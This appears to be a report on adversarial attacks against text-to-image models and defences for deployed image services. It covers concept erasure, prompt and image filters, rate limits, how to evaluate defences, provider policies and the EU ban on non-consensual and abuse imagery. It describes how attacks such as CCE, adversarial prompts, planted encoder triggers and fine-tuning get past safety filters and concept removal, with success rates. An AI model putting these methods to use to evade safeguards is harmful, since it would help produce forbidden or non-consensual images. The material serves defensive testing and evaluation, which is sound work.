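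The two aims could be combined by using a SafeText encoder as LEAF's reference. LEAF copies how its reference encoder handles clean text, so a misspelled prompt should then be treated like the correctly spelled one. In principle, this would deal with the "colck" problem for suppressed subjects.

There is less evidence for newer generators. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) works on embeddings instead of characters and includes misspelled prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, such as "a phto of sks dgo". Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two CLIP and one T5. LEAF versions exist for both CLIP designs but not for T5, so using them would harden two of the three encoders.

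This robustness may not last if the model is trained further. *SPQR* (2025) tested what happens to safety training when users later fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, such as another language or a specialised subject. Several methods, including AdvUnlearn, broke down. For most of the methods that were initially robust, small adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning. The benchmark didn't include LEAF, and resistance to typos may behave differently from the suppression of a subject. But LEAF is itself a light fine-tune of CLIP, so it would be worth repeating the attack tests after any further training of the text encoder.

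## Defending a deployed text-to-image service

The right defense for an image service depends on whom an attack would harm. If someone else altered the prompt, the victim is the user, who asked for a boat on a lake and got a picture of Rick Astley. If the user wrote the adversarial prompt, they get the picture they wanted, and any harm falls on third parties, such as a real person shown in the picture.

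Planted triggers are the main threat to users, because one tampered encoder or adapter affects every customer whose prompt contains the trigger. The five-character attack and the steering suffixes can also hurt users, but only if the extra text is inserted into their prompts. Defending users is fairly easy because they and the operator both want to stop these attacks. The operator can show users the exact prompt that was run, highlight letters from other alphabets, and load only encoders whose hashes match the publisher's. If a prompt looks suspicious, the operator can ask the user to confirm it, so a false alarm delays the user by only a few seconds.

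Users who attack the service are a harder problem. Steering attacks matter here only because users could use the same kind of search to generate something the operator forbids. Object removal and untargeted attacks matter much less, since a user who makes an object disappear from their own image harms nobody. An editing service carries another risk, because users can upload photographs of other people. Those people may have protected their photographs with small pixel changes, but the operator can't count on this.

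### What open weights take out of the operator's hands

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* is a current open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that can generate, edit and combine images. A company that runs it as a service can check prompts before they reach the model, check pictures before users see them, and keep logs. None of these safeguards are part of the weights, so someone who runs the model at home can leave them out.

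The only defences that stay with a published model are changes to its weights, and the SPQR benchmark showed that further training by the model's new owner can undo them. The publisher also can't recall copies already downloaded, whereas a closed service can quickly update its defences for all users.

The same weights can come with very different protection depending on the host. For example, NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* page offers a smaller FLUX.2 model as a hosted trial, and its terms also cover NVIDIA's own guardrail. To find out how well a service resists attack, a customer has to ask about the host as well as the model.

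### Checking the prompt and its embedding

The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for safety filters, includes a keyword filter with 1,082 entries across 14 such lists. Of these entries, 840 are for logos, political figures and cartoon characters. The other 11 lists, which cover subjects such as weapons or theft, have 20 to 34 entries each.

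A blocklist suits names better than subjects, because an operator can write down most of the cartoon characters it wants to block, but no short list covers everything a model has learned to associate with a subject such as pizza. Zhang, Wang and Liu's list of forbidden words for pizza missed "pepperoni". An operator can add that word, but the service will then also refuse requests for a pepperoni sandwich. Each added word stops some more attacks but also blocks some more legitimate requests. Zhang and colleagues observed in their 2024 survey that existing safety methods work fairly well on prompts that name the forbidden content and less well on adversarial prompts that leave those words out.

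Filtering by name also causes false alarms, because many names are ordinary words. If the logo list contained "apple", a plain text match would block prompts for the fruit.

A check on the embedding tests a prompt's meaning instead of its spelling. One of the filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* runs the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and passes the result to a classifier trained to recognise risky prompts. This can catch prompts that contain no listed word, and it especially suits steering attacks, because many of them move the prompt's embedding towards the target. The closer the embedding gets to the target, the easier the prompt should be to flag. If CLIP assigned 30% of Zhang, Wang and Liu's five-token prompts to the target, that 30% included about 64% of the successful ones.

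The remaining 36% would have got past such a check. The classifier probably works on CLIP's single embedding of the prompt, which the denoiser doesn't receive. If the model also uses T5, a CLIP-based check doesn't cover T5's output. A hardened encoder such as LEAF might at least stop a typo from changing how the classifier labels a prompt.

Some defences change the embedding instead of refusing the prompt. *PromptSafe* (2025) adds learned vectors to the prompt's embedding (prompt tuning) and uses a gate to control how strongly they act. It reports that 1.99% of outputs in its sexual category were unsafe, matching the best earlier method. On harmless prompts, its average CLIP score was 26.30, only 0.26 below that of unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

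An operator can't tell from that small average loss how many users would notice. Every picture could be very slightly worse, or 98% could be unchanged while the other 2% lose 13 points each, which would ruin them. The number of harmless prompts that produce visibly wrong pictures would be more useful, because for this kind of defence it is the counterpart of the number of wrongly refused prompts.

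### Removing a concept from the model

An operator can also try to make the model unable to draw something. ESD, a widely used method of concept removal, retrains the denoiser so that its noise prediction for the unwanted concept $c_e$ becomes

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ is the original denoiser and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a guidance scale of $-\eta$. Guidance normally exaggerates the features that make an image look like a church, while ESD trains the model to move away from those features by default.

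ESD trains on the concept's own name, so a different wording may still bring the church back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried to close this gap with AdvUnlearn. Each of its 1,000 training rounds starts with an attack on the current model, which looks for an altered prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back. The defender then trains on that prompt by minimising

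$$\ell_{ESD}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \tilde c, t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first term is the ESD loss on the altered prompt. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any difference between the new model and the original on harmless prompts $\tilde c$. These are the 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]" that remained after a language model removed those related to the concept.

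The researchers used 50 prompts and an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk to test the removal of churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured picture quality on 10,000 COCO captions using FID, which is higher when pictures are worse.

| Removal method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| SalUn | 62% | 17.38 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 60% | 20.95 | 0.300 |
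| EraseDiff | 52% | 17.46 | 0.310 |
| ScissorHands | 6% | 68.02 | 0.277 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 |

ScissorHands resists the attack as well as AdvUnlearn does, but its FID of 68 shows that it badly damaged ordinary pictures, and that damage would also keep the model from drawing churches. AdvUnlearn is an advance because it achieves the same resistance with a small loss of quality. However, the 6% figure represents only three of 50 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%.

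AdvUnlearn also differs from ESD in retraining the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which makes it hard to tell what adversarial training contributed. In a test on removing explicit images, AdvUnlearn left an attack success rate of 65% when it retrained the denoiser and 21% when it retrained the text encoder, with almost the same FID. But plain ESD on the text encoder, without any adversarial training, cut the rate to 3.5%, though it worsened FID to 59. So the encoder was hard to attack even before adversarial training, and AdvUnlearn mainly made the pictures usable. The harmless prompts in the second term may account for most of that improvement. Checking this would require a version that keeps those prompts and drops the attack, which the comparison doesn't include.

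The encoder was also less robust in models it wasn't trained with. The encoder from the explicit-image test kept the attack success rate to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the rate was 43% in the fine-tuned model Protogen and 61% in DreamShaper, which is also fine-tuned. An operator who offers dozens of fine-tuned models would have to test each one.

Concept removal doesn't refuse requests, so its drawbacks are easy to overlook. A user who asks for a wedding outside a church gets a wedding outside some other building, with no explanation. Images of chapels and monasteries may also get worse, because the language model screened church-related prompts out of the harmless set and nothing else in the loss preserves these related concepts. The quality scores would hardly reflect this, since few of 10,000 random captions mention a chapel.

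Adversarial training took 79 seconds per round, or almost 22 hours for all 1,000. A faster version with a single attack step took about three and a half hours and raised the success rate for explicit images from 21% to 29%.

Later methods such as SafeText (2025) also retrain the text encoder but don't need the denoiser during training. The fragility that SPQR found affects operators less than publishers of open weights, because an operator controls any further training. An operator who lets customers load their own adapters loses part of that advantage.

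### Checking the finished picture

The filters described so far use the prompt to predict what the image will show. A check on the finished image uses only the pixels, so it treats a picture of a pizza the same way whether the prompt asked for "pizza", "pepperoni" or a string of nonsense.

Two of the filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* use CLIP's image encoder. One is a classifier trained on the image embedding. The other, Q16, learns one representation of risky images and one of harmless images, then classifies each new image as risky or harmless by which representation its embedding is more similar to.

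A check on the generated picture runs only after the service has used the compute to generate it. The check also makes mistakes. A filter for pizzas might refuse a quiche, and a borderline picture could pass with one seed and fail with the next. A more basic limit is that pixels don't show whether a person agreed to appear. A realistic portrait could be a birthday present from the person it shows or a fake made without their consent, so the operator also needs the prompt, the uploaded photograph and perhaps some proof of consent.

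Combining checks helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a prompt check and an image check each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same attacks. Three of the four filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* use CLIP encoders, so their errors may well overlap.

### Rare attacks and what to do with alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of a million prompts, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

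$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each alarm, it would take 84 hours to check them all and confirm 95 attacks. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the result, so an operator with this problem should reduce false alarms first.

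How much this matters depends on what the service does after an alarm. Refusing one picture is a minor inconvenience to the user, who can rephrase the request, but false alarms add up across layers. If a service blocks a request whenever any of four independent checks flags it, and each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the service turns away 3.9% of harmless requests. It can require more evidence before taking more serious action. If two independent checks of the quality described above must both flag a request, they catch 90% of attacks, and 47% of the requests flagged by both are attacks.

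A service that keeps logs can judge an account by more than one request. Suppose an image check misses 5% of forbidden pictures, independently each time. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the service suspends the account after three blocked pictures, the chance falls to 14%.

A limit of three alarms would also affect honest users. Someone who makes 300 harmless pictures a month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, has a 58% chance of reaching it. False alarms also tend to cluster, because a user who writes about one awkward subject keeps triggering the same check. The limit should therefore apply to a short period, such as an hour, and a person should review the case before a permanent ban.

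Rate limits slow down attackers who need the service's pictures to guide their search. The genetic search in *RIATIG* generated 300 pictures for each new generation of prompts, so a limit of 100 pictures a day would make each generation take three days. But rate limits don't slow a search that uses only a published text encoder, because the service receives only the finished prompt.

### Testing a defence fairly

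Researchers have defeated both filters and concept removal in published tests, so a claim that a defence works is only as good as the attacks it faced. AdvUnlearn shows how much the choice matters. Its developers ran four attacks on each of several removed objects:

| Attack | Church | Parachute | Tench (a fish) | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
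| UnlearnDiffAtk | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| CCE | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

If PEZ had been the only attack tested, the removal would have looked nearly perfect. CCE does much better because it works on embeddings directly and isn't restricted to real text. A service that accepts only typed prompts could reasonably leave CCE out of its evaluation, but a publisher of open weights has to report the CCE results, since anyone with the weights can run the attack.

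A defence should also be tested against an attacker who knows about it and adapts to it, as LEAF was. Reusing adversarial prompts built on an undefended model mostly tests whether those particular prompts still work.

The number of pictures limits what a test can establish. If an attack fails on all of $n$ independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Fifty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 6%. Showing that fewer than one picture in 1,000 gets through takes about 3,000 tries with no successes. The tries have to cover many prompts as well as many seeds.

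The model that judges the pictures shouldn't be a CLIP model, particularly if the filter under test is one, because both could then miss the same pictures. People should also check a random sample, including pictures the model passed, because any successful attacks it missed would be among those.

Finally, the test has to include harmless prompts, and an average over random captions isn't enough. For a model with churches removed, the informative prompts are about chapels, castles and bell towers. For a filter, they are sentences that use a listed word in an innocent sense. A fair comparison sets every filter to the same rate of wrong refusals, because any filter can catch more attacks by refusing more prompts.

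### What providers say they do

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several layers of protection for the company's closed image service. The system can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A "safety reasoning model", trained to assess intent and policy, then checks all text and pictures that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This model has a clear advantage over separate filters because it has access to the prompt, the upload and the output, and a request can be a problem as a whole even when each part is acceptable. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful content in the training data. The company's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for a newer model, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

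Black Forest Labs relies more on measures before release, which makes sense for a company that publishes weights. According to its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, the company filters unsafe content out of its training data, with partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and then trains the model further to reduce unsafe behaviour. On its own API, it filters prompts, uploads and outputs for unlawful content "when law requires", and it helps business customers choose a level of moderation. Whoever builds a service on the model therefore bears much of the responsibility. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) also mentions using datasets to develop and test safety measures.

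Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it also had an outside firm, Cinder, attack early, intermediate and final versions of its models to test whether they could produce child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, from prompts alone and from uploaded pictures. Cinder ran the same tests on leading open-weight models from other companies. The comparison shows how much a new release adds to what people can already do, although a model can match its competitors and still be unsafe.

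### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the bans apply from 2 December 2026.

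A general image model can produce such pictures without having been made for it, so the regulation sets out when a provider is liable. A provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to produce this material. It also may not offer a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that comes to light. A company or person who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

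The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards that match the layers above quite closely: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. These measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them. An adversarial prompt doesn't modify the system, so on a plain reading a provider has to expect such prompts. Testing against adapted attacks is therefore also useful as legal evidence. Under the preamble, corrective measures depend partly on how the provider distributes the system, but open-source releases are not exempt.

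Testing this safeguard raises a legal problem because a successful attack could create illegal material. For child sexual abuse material, the preamble allows legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence.

Breaches of the EU bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so what counts as adequate safeguards isn't settled.

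Enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays Politico's reporting, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise the AI Act.

Providers also have a separate duty to mark generated images, including harmless ones, as artificial in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, while older systems had until 2 December. A mark doesn't stop an attack, but it can help people who later see the image recognise it as generated.
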